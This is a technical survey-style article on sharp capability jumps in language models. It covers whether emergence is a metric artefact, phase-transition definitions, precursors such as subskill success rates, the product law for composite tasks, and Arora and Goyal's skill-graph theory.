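# Models of Sharp Capability Transitions in Language Models and the Precursors They Predict

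## What counts as a real jump and what counts as a precursor

A sharp transition in a language model is a large change in some ability over a small change in model size, training data or training time. Researchers began to collect examples in the early 2020s, when several companies had built families of models that differed mainly in scale and found that the largest could do things at which the smaller ones failed almost completely. They still disagree about how many of these jumps are real, and partly about what "real" should mean. The answer matters to anyone who wants to predict what a model will be able to do before paying to train it. If a jump has a mechanism, parts of that mechanism may already exist in a smaller or less trained model, where a suitable test could detect them. A precursor is a measurable sign, like this, of an ability that the model does not yet show.

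A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its parameters are its adjustable numbers, often billions of them. At each training step, the training program compares the model's predictions with a batch of real text and shifts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The loss measures this error. It is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, 0.9 gives 0.11, and 1 gives zero.

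The average loss over a large body of text falls very regularly with scale. Evaluators, however, usually score a task by accuracy, the share of questions that the model gets right. Exact match counts an answer as right only if the whole output equals the target string. Multiple-choice grading counts it as right if the model puts more probability on the correct option than on any other. Much of the dispute over which jumps are real comes from the way both rules turn probabilities into a yes or a no.

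### The first reports and the measurement objection

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. In one of its examples, a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute and then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. For three-digit addition alone, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites accuracies of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

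The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers reasonably suspected the architecture or the training objective, but Google later beat chance with PaLM, a model of the same general design, by scaling up to 540 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that scoring long answers by exact match can hide steady gains. On six of the tasks with jumps, they found that cross-entropy improved even in small models whose scores were flat. They thought this explained the jumps only partly, at best, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

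A year later, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed this doubt into a full alternative explanation. They assume that the loss per token follows a power law, (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability of getting one token right is then p = exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises smoothly with N. If a task needs L correct tokens in a row and errors are independent, accuracy is about p^L. They concede that errors are not independent, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves. The table applies the two common scoring rules to seven made-up models in which p rises in equal steps.

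| Probability of the correct token | Two-option question, multiple-choice grade | Five-token answer, exact match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.35 | 0% | 0.5% |
| 0.45 | 0% | 1.8% |
| 0.55 | 100% | 5.0% |
| 0.65 | 100% | 11.6% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 23.7% |
| 0.85 | 100% | 44.4% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 77.4% |

The left-hand column has no jump. The middle column jumps sharply if every question is equally hard, because the grade flips when the probability passes 0.5. In the exact-match column, the last two steps supply about 70% of the rise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a more extreme case in which the probability of the right answer climbs from 0.01 to 0.45 on every question, but accuracy stays at zero because one wrong answer remains slightly more probable. The example also refutes the argument from classification tasks, because multiple-choice grading has a cutoff too.

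Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the idea on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' outputs fixed but replaced accuracy with token edit distance, roughly the number of tokens that must change to correct the answer, and the sharp jumps became gradual improvements. They also generated more test questions, and every model in the family then scored above chance. A small test can make a weak ability look absent, since a model whose true accuracy is 0.5% has about a 60% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions. They also examined BIG-Bench, a suite of more than 200 benchmarks, and found that more than 92% of its hand-labelled emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and the multiple-choice grade.

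### Where the objection stops

A continuous metric can be smooth because it doesn't measure what the task requires. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of scoring answers to 10 + 11 by their average digit-by-digit distance from 21. The answers 22 and 11 get the same score because each has one digit that is off by one, although 22 misses by 1 and 11 misses by 10. Token edit distance has the same problem. Berti and colleagues point out that 2724, given as the answer to 4237 + 5487, is one edit away from the correct 9724 but wrong by 7000.

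This reply correctly shows that a smooth curve under a badly chosen metric is no evidence of steady progress at arithmetic. But it does not establish that the progress is sudden, since a metric that weighted digits by their place value could also turn out smooth. Establishing that would require cases where the jump still appears under a sensible continuous metric.

Some jumps remain even under metrics that give partial credit. Berti and colleagues report that Du and colleagues tested models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on two broad knowledge exams with the Brier score, the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth, and still found jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the same score to smooth away LaMDA's jumps on other tasks, so the choice of metric cannot explain every jump. Gu and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They mixed synthetic biographies into ordinary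 web text and found that below a critical share of biographies, the model memorised essentially none of them, even after thousands of repetitions of each fact. The transition was also visible in the validation loss, which is assumed to be smooth by those who argue that jumps come from the choice of metric. Translation from French, often cited as a jump under a partial-credit metric, is weaker evidence because its metric, BLEU, multiplies together match rates for word sequences of several lengths and is therefore far from linear in the share of correct tokens.

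The survey of BIG-Bench also has a weakness. Schaeffer and colleagues screened for jumps with a score that divides the total rise by the typical step between neighbouring models, and Berti and colleagues object to the cutoff of 100. Four models at 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would score only 8.5, despite the large rise between the last two. Sun and Wang examined thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But pooling models from many developers would hide a jump even if each family had one, because the scale at which an ability appears depends on data quality and other choices, as Wei and colleagues had noted.

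### Three senses of "real"

People in this debate often mean different things by a "real" jump. Some call a jump real if it still appears under a continuous metric. Others require the system to have a critical point, as water does at freezing. A third group requires the network to have acquired a new internal structure. The jump in the table's exact-match column meets none of these criteria if it results only from a gradual sharpening of probabilities. Other jumps meet some of the criteria but not all.

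The idea of a critical point comes from physics, and Lubana and colleagues apply the vocabulary around it to neural networks. The control variable is the quantity being changed, such as temperature for water, or parameters, data or training steps for a model. A phase is a range of that variable over which the system's properties change smoothly, and a phase transition occurs when the system moves from one phase to another at a critical value. Physicists track the transition with an order parameter, which measures the structure whose formation drives the change. When a liquid turns into a crystal, the order parameter is how closely the bonds between neighbouring particles line up. Zhao adds that an order parameter is most convincing when it is different from the score it is meant to explain.

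Strictly, a phase transition is sharp only in the limit of an infinitely large system, and the curve for any finite system is rounded. A critical point can be identified by how this rounding shrinks as the system grows. Zhao gives the standard description, in which the width of the transition falls as s^(−1/ν), where s is the size of the system and ν is a constant specific to the transition. With ν = 1, a system ten times as large has a transition one tenth as wide.

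A crossover is a steep change that never sharpens in this way, and Schaeffer and colleagues' formula is an example. With a = −α, the formula gives accuracy as exp(−L(c/N)^a), where L is the length of the answer and N is the number of parameters. Accuracy climbs from 10% to 90% as L(c/N)^a falls from 2.30 to 0.105, a factor of about 22. N must therefore grow by a factor of 22^(1/a), which is 22 if a is 1 and about 480 if a is 0.5. A longer answer moves the climb to larger models but doesn't change the ratio of sizes it spans. When testing for a real jump over model size, the parameters are already the control variable, so the "size" that grows has to be something else, such as the number of facts or skills involved.

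The three senses of a jump do not always occur together. Percolation, the joining of scattered clusters in a network once it has enough links, has a true critical point, but the share of the network in the largest cluster grows continuously from zero there. The limiting curve has a kink and no jump, and a finite network smooths even the kink, so someone plotting a continuous metric could easily mistake a genuine phase transition for a gentle bend. Gu and colleagues' results on biographies show a jump even with a continuous metric. They suggest that a model of limited capacity does best by using none of it on rare facts until those facts become common enough, which requires no new kind of circuit. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but succeeds on unseen ones only after much further training. The test loss drops sharply and a new internal algorithm takes over, but, as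 Zhao notes, the experiments usually have no large-system limit in which to look for a critical point.

Lubana and colleagues build their definition mainly on structure. On their account a capability is emergent along some axis of scaling if it meets three conditions:

- performance improves nonlinearly on a task that requires the capability;
- several tasks show such improvement at the same time;
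- the model acquires a structure that underlies the data and is instrumental to the capability, and progress in the capability tracks the learning of that structure.

In Lubana and colleagues' own experiment, on an artificial language, the rules of grammar serve as the structure. The condition about several tasks partly answers the measurement objection. By Schaeffer and colleagues' formula, performance should rise later on tasks with longer answers, so exact-match scoring does not easily explain a simultaneous rise on tasks with answers of different lengths. The condition about structure is looser than it looks, since Lubana and colleagues deliberately leave "structure" informal and require only a correlation. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, whose argument Berti and colleagues adopt, are stricter. They require a simplified internal mechanism that explains the behaviour well enough to make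 the individual weights irrelevant. According to Berti and colleagues, most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued have not been tested against this requirement.

### Jumps over size, data and training time

A curve over model size compares different networks, each at the end of training, while a curve over training time follows a single network. The two can lead to different predictions, because an early checkpoint of a large model differs from a small model that has finished training.

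Published curves often don't separate the effects of compute, parameters, data and training time. Wei and colleagues got similar curves when they plotted ability against training compute and against parameters, but only because developers had usually increased the two together. DeepMind's Chinchilla is an exception, with a quarter of the parameters of the company's earlier model Gopher but about the same training compute. Data and training time increase together when the model sees each example once, as in Lubana and colleagues' experiment. In grokking, the data are fixed and only the number of steps grows.

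Pre-training loss is one candidate for a common yardstick. Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes performed about equally well on a task once they reached the same loss, and that on some tasks the jump came at a particular loss value. Comparing models by loss would let a partly trained large model stand in for a small one. This approach has limits, however, because Elhady and colleagues produced two models with matching loss on text but very different downstream abilities.

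### Four kinds of precursor

If the metric creates the jump, the precursor is improvement on a better metric, such as the probability small models assign to the correct answer. But as Wei and colleagues observed of their cross-entropy curves, this improvement does not by itself show the scale at which accuracy will rise sharply. Accounts that attribute the jump to more than the metric predict other precursors.

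The most direct precursors are subskills the model already has. A model that cannot yet add four-digit numbers may already be able to add single digits and carry a one, and testing these subskills separately would show this. Detecting this kind of precursor doesn't require access to the network's internals, but the tester has to know what the subskills are.

Partial internal structure is harder to see. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes progress measures, which are numbers computed from a model's internals that change continuously while a mechanism forms. In networks that grok modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), these measures show the general algorithm growing throughout the long period when test accuracy barely changes. In language models that learn to fill in masked words, attention heads (the components that pass information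 between positions in a text) come to follow syntactic relations before scores on a grammar test improve. Suppressing that pattern delays the improvement.

These cases depend on a gap between a model's behaviour and its internals, which can take several forms. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually take on the same function and only their combined effect rises sharply. A search for one component that suddenly switched on would find nothing, even though the jump in behaviour is real. A specific ability can also change sharply while barely affecting the overall loss. When language models form the heads that let them continue a repeated sequence, they abruptly get better at using earlier context, but the loss curve shows only a small bump. Different components can also take over the same algorithm as training continues.

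At a model size where most training runs fail to produce an ability, a few may succeed because of their seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data. The split between failed and successful runs can persist under continuous metrics. Most of the models lack the ability and a few have it in full, whereas a single model that gets one question in 200 right has a weak ability that a larger test would reveal. A developer can see this precursor only by training the same model more than once.

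Finally, statistical warning signs are changes in general measurements of a training run that tend to come before a transition. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) lists several from earlier work, including spectral measurements, which describe how a network's weights or activity spread over independent directions, and oscillations in the loss that predict whether a network will grok. Researchers can use these signs without knowing the ability's parts or mechanism in advance, but for the same reason, an oscillating loss gives little indication of which ability will emerge. Barez and colleagues also caution that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective, from researchers who knew that a transition had happened and searched the saved checkpoints for something that preceded it.

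## Tasks that need every subskill at once

Adding four-digit numbers is a composite task, meaning that a model succeeds only if it applies several subskills together. Its success rate on such a task can stay near zero while every subskill improves steadily, then rise quickly once all of them are nearly reliable.

### The product law

Suppose a task needs n subskills and the model applies each one correctly with probability p. If the successes are independent, the chance of getting all n right is p^n. With ten subskills, the success rate is 0.11 at p = 0.8, 0.35 at p = 0.9 and 0.90 at p = 0.99. At p = 0.5, the model succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, so it would score zero on most tests.

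*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the law in terms of errors. If each of N steps fails with probability ε, the whole chain succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). The outcome therefore depends mostly on εN, the expected number of errors per attempt. To succeed half the time, a model can make at most about 0.7 errors per attempt on average, which means an error rate per subskill of about 7% with ten subskills and 0.7% with a hundred.

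A model is rarely equally good at every subskill. Its success rate on the whole task is then the product of its success rates on the subskills, so one weak subskill can largely determine the result. For example, nine subskills at 0.99 and one at 0.1 give 0.09. As the weak subskill improves, the success rate on the whole task rises in proportion, so it rises exactly as suddenly as that subskill does.

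Independence is the bigger assumption. Without it, the composite's success rate can fall anywhere between one minus the sum of the subskills' error rates and the success rate of the weakest subskill. For ten subskills, that range is 0 to 0.9 when each is at 0.9, but only 0.90 to 0.99 when each is at 0.99. The assumption therefore matters most when the composite is partway through its rise, which is when a forecaster needs it.

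### Waiting for the last subskill

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to training time. In this model, the network has a fixed chance q of learning any given subskill at each training step, and it never forgets one. After t steps, it has learned that subskill with probability 1 − (1 − q)^t. If the subskills are independent, it has learned all n with probability (1 − (1 − q)^t)^n.

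Setting this equal to a target P and solving for t gives t = ln(1 − P^(1/n)) / ln(1 − q). When n is large, P^(1/n) is close to 1 − ln(1/P)/n, and when q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q. The time to reach P is then about [ln n − ln ln(1/P)]/q. The number of subskills appears only in the ln n term, so adding subskills delays the rise without changing its shape. The table gives the approximate number of steps for q = 0.01.

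| Subskills | Steps to reach 10% | Steps to reach 50% | Steps to reach 90% | Steps from 10% to 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 69 | 229 | 219 |
| 10 | 157 | 269 | 454 | 296 |
| 100 | 376 | 495 | 682 | 306 |
| 1,000 | 604 | 724 | 911 | 307 |

As a task combines more subskills, the rise in its learning curve gets slightly wider in training steps and then settles at about 3.1/q, while the flat stretch before it gets longer. Okawa and colleagues nonetheless describe the curves as much sharper. The rise does look steeper on a logarithmic time axis, because the time to reach 90% falls from 22 times the time to reach 10% to only 1.5 times. Dividing time by ln n, where n is the number of subskills, would produce a true step in the limit of infinite n. But the midpoint keeps moving later as n grows, so no fixed number of training steps acts as a critical point, and the transition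 is a crossover when training steps are the control variable.

The smooth curve is also an average over many imagined runs. In any single run of this toy model, the composite ability is absent until the last subskill arrives and complete from then on. When one subskill is missing, the expected wait is 1/q, or 100 steps here, however many subskills the task needs. The standard deviation of that wait is also about 100 steps. So a tester who finds 99 of 100 subskills in place knows that the ability is close but can't predict precisely when it will appear.

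### When the product is the quantity that matters

Schaeffer and colleagues' measurement objection uses the same formula, p^n, with tokens in place of subskills, so we can't tell from the formula alone which account is correct. Averaging the subskill scores instead of multiplying them usually removes the jump.

Whether that is a fair replacement depends on how useful partial success is. A translation with one clumsy word in ten is nearly as useful as a perfect one, but a bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number fails. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, makes this argument for prompts that impose several requirements, such as an essay in exactly three paragraphs that avoids one letter and includes certain words. When given eight requirements, 15 language models met each one about 41% of the time but met all eight only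 5.7% of the time, which is the relevant rate for software that rejects any output with a violation.

Unlike a long answer, the answer to a composite task can be a single token that depends on ten subskills, as when a model has to give the last digit of a long calculation without writing out the steps. Edit distance can't smooth a sharp rise in accuracy on such a task, because there is only one token to get right, and the probability of that token would itself stay near the guessing rate before climbing. Subskills can also have their own tests and learning curves. The product law then predicts that every subskill should become reliable before the whole task does, an ordering that exact match over tokens doesn't predict.

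### An image model that learned colour late

Okawa and colleagues tested their account on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Each training image showed one object with a shape (circle or triangle), a colour (red or blue) and a size (large or small), and the model received these properties as a three-digit code. They trained the model on four of the eight combinations, the large red circle and the three objects that differ from it in one property. To produce the other four, the model had to combine what it had learned.

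Rough shapes and sizes appeared by the 4th epoch (pass through the training data). Most objects came out red until about the 10th. Around the 20th, the model began to produce blue objects in new combinations one change away from a training example. The small blue triangle, two changes away, appeared abruptly around the 40th. Progress towards that triangle looked smooth when the scores for shape, size and color were added, but sudden when they were multiplied.

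The multiplied score is the weak point. Okawa and colleagues trained three simple classifiers, called probes, to grade the images, one for each property, and defined accuracy as the product of the probabilities that the probes gave to the intended values. This score multiplies its parts whatever the diffusion model does, so the contrast between the two curves illustrates the measurement objection without answering it. An appendix instead defines accuracy as the share of 50 generated images on which all three probes are right. This version could test independence, because the share need not equal the product of the three separate success rates.

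The curves for the separate properties are more informative. Shape and size were good well before the end, but colour was not good until the last stage, which delayed the small blue triangle. The composite jumps here mainly because its one weak subskill does. Three factors are too few to add much steepness.

The timing also conflicts with the toy model, in which a subskill, once learned, works in every combination. The diffusion model could colour some new combinations blue at epoch 20 but needed about twenty more epochs to colour a small triangle blue. A forecast that measured accuracy on "blue" from the easier combinations and multiplied it by the accuracies of the other subskills would have predicted success too early.

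Combinations still improved in order of their distance from the training set when Okawa and colleagues added background colour as a fourth property. The pattern was less consistent on 15,000 photographs of faces, where one new combination improved before those in the training set. They attribute this to the imbalance between men and women in the photographs.

### The order in which language models learn parts and wholes

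In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for such an order in real language models. Their "implicit curriculum" hypothesis holds that pretraining teaches component skills before the skills that combine them, in a stable order that different models share. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, forming a plural, naming a capital city and translating a word. They also wrote 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires forming the "-ing" form and capitalizing it, and turning "hola" into "olleh" requires translating the word into English and reversing it.

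The paper tested these tasks on saved checkpoints from four model families with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. It used about 20 checkpoints per model, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training. The text refers to nine models, but the main comparison includes ten. A task counted as learned at the first checkpoint where exact-match accuracy passed a fixed threshold, which was 80% in the main comparison.

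The models learned the tasks in similar orders. They learned copying and simple questions about what a pronoun refers to early, followed by changes of case, then word forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Multi-step arithmetic was among the late tasks. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between orders (1 for identical, 0 for unrelated) averaged 0.81 and never fell below 0.64. It was 0.87 even between Amber, trained mainly on ordinary language, and Crystal, trained mainly on code. Some of this agreement may come from tasks that neither model in a pair learned, because Liu and colleagues tied all of a model's unlearned tasks for last place, which raises the correlation.

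The results on composites and their components are weaker. In 54 of 76 cases the composite emerged no earlier than its components, in 19 it emerged before one of them, and in three it emerged before both. Under the product law, a composite should never emerge before a component, because it can't score higher than its weakest one. Two equally good components, for example, must each reach 89% before their product reaches 80%. The 54 cases also include ties, where a composite and a component passed the threshold at the same checkpoint, which can easily happen with only about 20 checkpoints per model.

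Some inversions probably come from the tests. All three cases in which the composite came before both parts involve finding a first letter. The example given for the simple version of that task is a whole sentence, "the cat went up the tree", whereas the composites start from a single word, so the simple version may be harder than the composites. In other cases, a model may have seen the capitalised French word in its training text and not need to translate and then capitalise. Liu and colleagues use the dependencies to describe how they built the tasks and make no claim about what the models compute.

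They also tried to predict the learning curve of a composite task without using that task's scores. For each task, they computed a function vector, an average of the network's internal activity while it performs the task correctly. They then estimated the composite task's accuracy at each checkpoint from the accuracies of other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors. On 26 composite tasks, the squared correlation between predicted and actual curves averaged between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. The mean absolute error was about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

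When Liu and colleagues used only the simple tasks, the error rose to 0.24 on average. The squared correlation fell much less, and for the largest model it rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86. Squared correlation ignores errors in the height of a curve, so the simple tasks captured much of the timing of a composite task's improvement but not how well the model performs it. Liu and colleagues interpret the gap as a bottleneck in composition, meaning that compos­ite tasks share something their components lack. But their regression doesn't multiply component accuracies, so it doesn't show how much of the gap multiplying them would close.

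The method also does not forecast an ability before it appears, as a precursor would need to. It takes the held-out task's function vector from prompts that the model answered correctly, so it needs a model that can already do the task sometimes. The prediction at each checkpoint also uses the other tasks' scores at that same checkpoint, not earlier ones. Liu and colleagues dropped tasks whose curves were almost flat, mostly compositions with reversal that stayed at zero, so the method was never tested on abilities that failed to appear.

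The correlation between models also depends on the threshold. When they defined emergence as reaching 50% or 80% of a model's own best score, the average correlation dropped to about 0.5, and for one pair it was only 0.08. They suggest that a weak model can reach half of a low maximum early without being competent at the task. That is plausible, but it means the shared order is the order in which models become usable at tasks, which may differ from the order in which they start to learn them. Exact-match scoring is another confound, because a reversed or capitalised word often takes more tokens than the ordinary word, and longer answers pass an exact-match threshold later even if composition adds no difficulty. Some tests are also very small. Basic arithmetic has ten questions, so a model with a true accuracy of 70% has about a 15% chance of scoring above 80% at any one checkpoint.

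### Testing independence with stacked instructions

Prompts with many requirements offer a more direct test, because a program can check each requirement separately. Vasileva measured how often pairs of requirements fail together, using a correlation that is 0 if failures are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The average across 601 pairs was 0.067, and about half the pairs were within 0.05 of zero. The few high values came from requirements that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an essay with the wrong number of sentences fails both a sentence count and an acrostic.

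These results seem to fit the product law, but the law underestimates joint success when applied to the average pass rate. That average was 41% at eight requirements, which predicts a joint success rate of 0.41^8, or 0.08%, while the models achieved 5.7%. Averaging over models of unequal ability can produce a gap of this size. The best of the 15 models met 80% of requirements overall and the worst about 16%. In a hypothetical group where half the models pass each requirement 80% of the time and half 2% of the time, the average pass rate is also 41%, but the average joint success rate on eight requirements is 8.4%. Forecasting success on a composite task therefore requires multiplying pass rates within each model, and ideally within items of similar difficulty, before averaging.

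Vasileva's own comparison has a related problem. Joint success is 26 points above the product at one requirement and about one point above it at twelve. A prompt with one requirement has nothing to combine, so the 26-point gap can't be a benefit of combination. It probably arises because the baseline pools pass rates from prompts with few requirements and prompts with many.

Models perform each subskill less reliably when a prompt requires more of them at once. Each extra requirement cut the average pass rate by about 8% of its previous value, from 72% for one requirement to 41% for eight. Testing a model on each instruction alone will therefore overestimate how well it follows several together. Five tries raised success by at most 22 to 24 points in three models, compared with the 51 to 54 points expected if attempts were independent, so the models must often have failed repeatedly on the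 same prompts. The fitted curve falls exponentially as requirements are added and has no critical point, although Vasileva calls the collapse a phase transition.

The success rate for a pair of instructions can also be lower or higher than the product of their separate rates. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) tested 231 pairs and set aside 15 that no answer could satisfy. They report that about 12% of the rest did significantly worse than the product, although that figure lies outside their confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6%. Requests for both exactly five bullet points and a section on assumptions never succeeded, even though the two are compatible. Some other pairs did better than the product. For example, requiring a section made it easier to include named sources.

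A simple forecast can still work within one model. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) fitted a logistic regression that predicts success from the number of instructions. It estimated success on unseen combinations with an error of about 10%. When fitted on prompts with up to nine instructions, it predicted success on ten with an average error of 0.03. These forecasts extrapolate to more instructions for an existing model, so they provide little evidence about whether subskill scores extrapolate to a larger model.

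The product law also doesn't account for order. *CDR-Bench* (2026) tests models on cleaning up texts by applying several operations in a given sequence. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4 solved 30% of single operations, 23% of sequences where order didn't matter and 14% of those where it did. DeepSeek-V4-Flash dropped from 24% when order didn't matter to 5% when it did. The texts differ between the sets, so difficulty may explain part of the drop, but keeping track of the sequence looks like a separate subskill.

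### Proficient skills that fail together

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (November 2026) is the most severe test of independence. The experiments use soft prompts, which are short blocks of learned input vectors that teach a language model a new operation without changing its weights. The researchers trained a separate block for each of six operations on digit strings, then put two blocks into the same prompt and asked for the combined result. For example, shifting 26647378 one place to the left gives 66473782, and then swapping neighbouring digits gives 66747328. They used four base models and 27 ordered pairs of operations, and repeated the training with three seeds. A second set of skills edited names and totals in short records.

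Nearly all the digit skills worked well alone, but pairs of skills almost always failed in a single call. Average accuracy on pairs was 0.9% to 6.4% for digits and 1.1% to 7.6% for records. When the model applied the first skill in one call and the second skill to that output in another, accuracy rose to between 88% and 100%. For every digit pair, one-call accuracy was significantly below the product of the two skills' separate accuracies in at least two of the three seeds. For the largest digit model, the product was 88.5% and the observed accuracy was about 1%.

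A control with familiar partners rules out the simplest explanation, that the models can't carry out two operations in one call. The researchers had trained the base models on seven other digit operations, and six of these also appeared in each new skill's training. Combined with one of those six, the new skills reached a median accuracy of 100% in both orders on every base model. On one model, however, 26 of 108 combinations fell below 90% when the older operation came first. The control also can't show whether it matters more that the partner appeared in the new skill's training or in the base model's, because these partners appeared in both.

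Another experiment partly separates them. The researchers retrained each skill next to frozen blocks for other new operations, and median accuracy on those combinations rose to 98.0% on one model and 95.3% on another. They then replaced the partner blocks with others they had trained independently on the same operations. Every replacement scored at least 90% on its own, yet accuracy on the combinations fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. The skills had apparently adapted to particular partner blocks rather than learning to combine with the operations themselves.

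Distance in the prompt explains some of the failures. An empty gap of 20 positions between a skill and its input suppressed 63 of 66 skills. Even after training made the skills robust to inserted material, a second skill disrupted the first in 73 of 81 cases on the smallest model. Searches inside the networks found no common cause.

These results refute the idea that proficiency alone guarantees the product. They are weaker evidence about ordinary pretraining, where a model learns its skills together from texts that constantly mix them. The older digit operations, which the base models had learned in combination, followed the law much more closely. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 99% on single operations on eight-digit strings and 97.5% on pairs of different operations. Models may therefore acquire independence by practising combinations. The study didn't test whether writing out an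 intermediate result within a single call would fix the failing pairs, though the two-call results suggest it might.

Models can also fail to choose the right skills to combine. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 open models examples of two simple word tasks, plus a few examples that combined them. More examples of the simple tasks usually made the models worse at the combination. Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the examples of each simple task rose from 2 to 30. The models often performed just one of the two operations, apparently because they matched the question to whichever kind of example was most common.

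### The precursor

If the product law holds, a small model that fails a composite task should already show measurable subskills, and the product of their success rates should predict its success rate on the composite task. The subskill rates give a much stronger signal than the composite score. With ten subskills at 0.5 each, a tester would need thousands of attempts to measure the composite rate but only about a hundred questions for each subskill. To forecast the composite rate of a larger model, the tester can project each subskill's rate to that scale and multiply the projected rates.

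The projection has to be accurate, because multiplying the subskill success rates magnifies errors. If the true rate per subskill could be anywhere from 0.93 to 0.97, a task with ten subskills would succeed between 48% and 74% of the time. With fifty subskills, the range is 3% to 22%. The weakest subskill deserves the most attention, since it alone can keep the success rate on the whole task near zero.

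Combining subskills may itself be a skill. A simple way to allow for this is to write the composite's success rate as c times the product of the subskill rates, where c is the rate at which the model combines skills it can apply separately. The value of c was about 0.01 in the failing digit pairs on the largest model, and close to 1 among the older operations.

A tester can estimate c in a small model by testing it on pairs of subskills it has already mastered. A value near 1 supports the forecast. A value far below 1 means that the composite task also depends on something the subskill tests don't measure, and c could itself rise suddenly. Even a value near 1 on pairs might not hold for ten subskills at once, or for a pair the model has never practised. In Arora and Goyal's theory, competence at combinations improves along with single skills as the loss falls. If the theory is right, c should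 need no separate forecast.

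## Graphs linking texts to the skills they require

Even a short paragraph usually takes several skills to understand, so a model that predicts ordinary text well must already be combining skills. Arora and Goyal (2023) use this observation in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* to derive a model's competence at skills, and at sets of skills, from its loss, without listing the skills or explaining how training works. Their theory predicts no threshold. Other researchers kept its description of texts and skills but added a rule for how a model learns from a text, which produces a sharp transition.

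### From loss to competence

A skill graph has skills on one side and short pieces of text on the other, and links each text to the skills needed to understand it. Arora and Goyal's example is an old puzzle sentence: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To understand it, a reader has to resolve the pronoun "they", understand "because" and know something about councils and demonstrations. Arora and Goyal assume that, for each text, an unknown process draws k skills at random and then generates text that requires them. The number of skills can be huge, as long as there are far more texts.

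Cloze questions, which are multiple-choice questions added to a text at test time, measure a model's understanding. In the example of the councilmen and the demonstrators, the question would be who feared violence. A human reader is certain of the answer, while a model that gives the two groups equal probability has a cross-entropy of 0.69. All of that is excess loss, the part due to the model's shortcomings rather than the unpredictability of language.

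As models and their training data grow, excess loss shrinks proportionally much faster than total loss. A formula fitted to DeepMind's Chinchilla models puts the total at 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.61 is the loss due to the unpredictability of language, and the rest is excess. For a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the total is 2.50, of which 0.89 is excess. Increasing both tenfold halves the excess to 0.44 but lowers the total only to 2.05.

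Arora and Goyal then assume that a model's average loss on cloze questions stays within a small factor, such as 1.1, of its excess loss on ordinary text. They define competence at a skill as the fraction of texts requiring it on which the model answers correctly. Competence at a set of skills is the same fraction for texts that require the whole set. A wrong answer counts against every skill the text requires, even if only one of them caused the mistake. The measure is therefore conservative, and the theory needs no definition of what it means to combine skills.

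### Errors that could fall anywhere

Arora and Goyal treat a model's errors as if an adversary had placed them, because the model has trained on part of the graph and its errors may depend on the graph in ways nobody understands. If a model's errors on 5% of texts fell at random, every skill would have an error rate of about 5%, but the errors could instead be concentrated in a few skills. With 1,000 skills and eight per text, a model could fail every text that requires any of six particular skills, answer everything else correctly, and still make errors on about 5% of texts.

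Their main theorem limits the damage. Let θ be the share of texts with errors, α the share of skills allowed to do badly, and β the factor by which a bad skill's error rate exceeds θ. Here β is greater than 1 and αβ less than 1. Wherever the errors fall, at least a share 1 − α of the skills have an error rate of at most βθ, provided that

H(θ) < kθ · D(αβ‖α).

This is a compact form of Arora and Goyal's inequality. H(θ) is the entropy −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ), with logarithms to base 2. D(x‖y) is x log(x/y) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − y)). It measures how unlikely a coin with probability y of heads is to come up heads in a fraction x of many tosses.

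With n texts, there are about 2 to the power H(θ)n ways to choose which ones contain errors. For any one choice, the chance that random links concentrate the errors on a bad group of skills is about 2 to the power −kθnD(αβ‖α). If this chance shrinks faster than the number of choices grows, almost every random graph contains no bad choice, so even an adversary can't find one.

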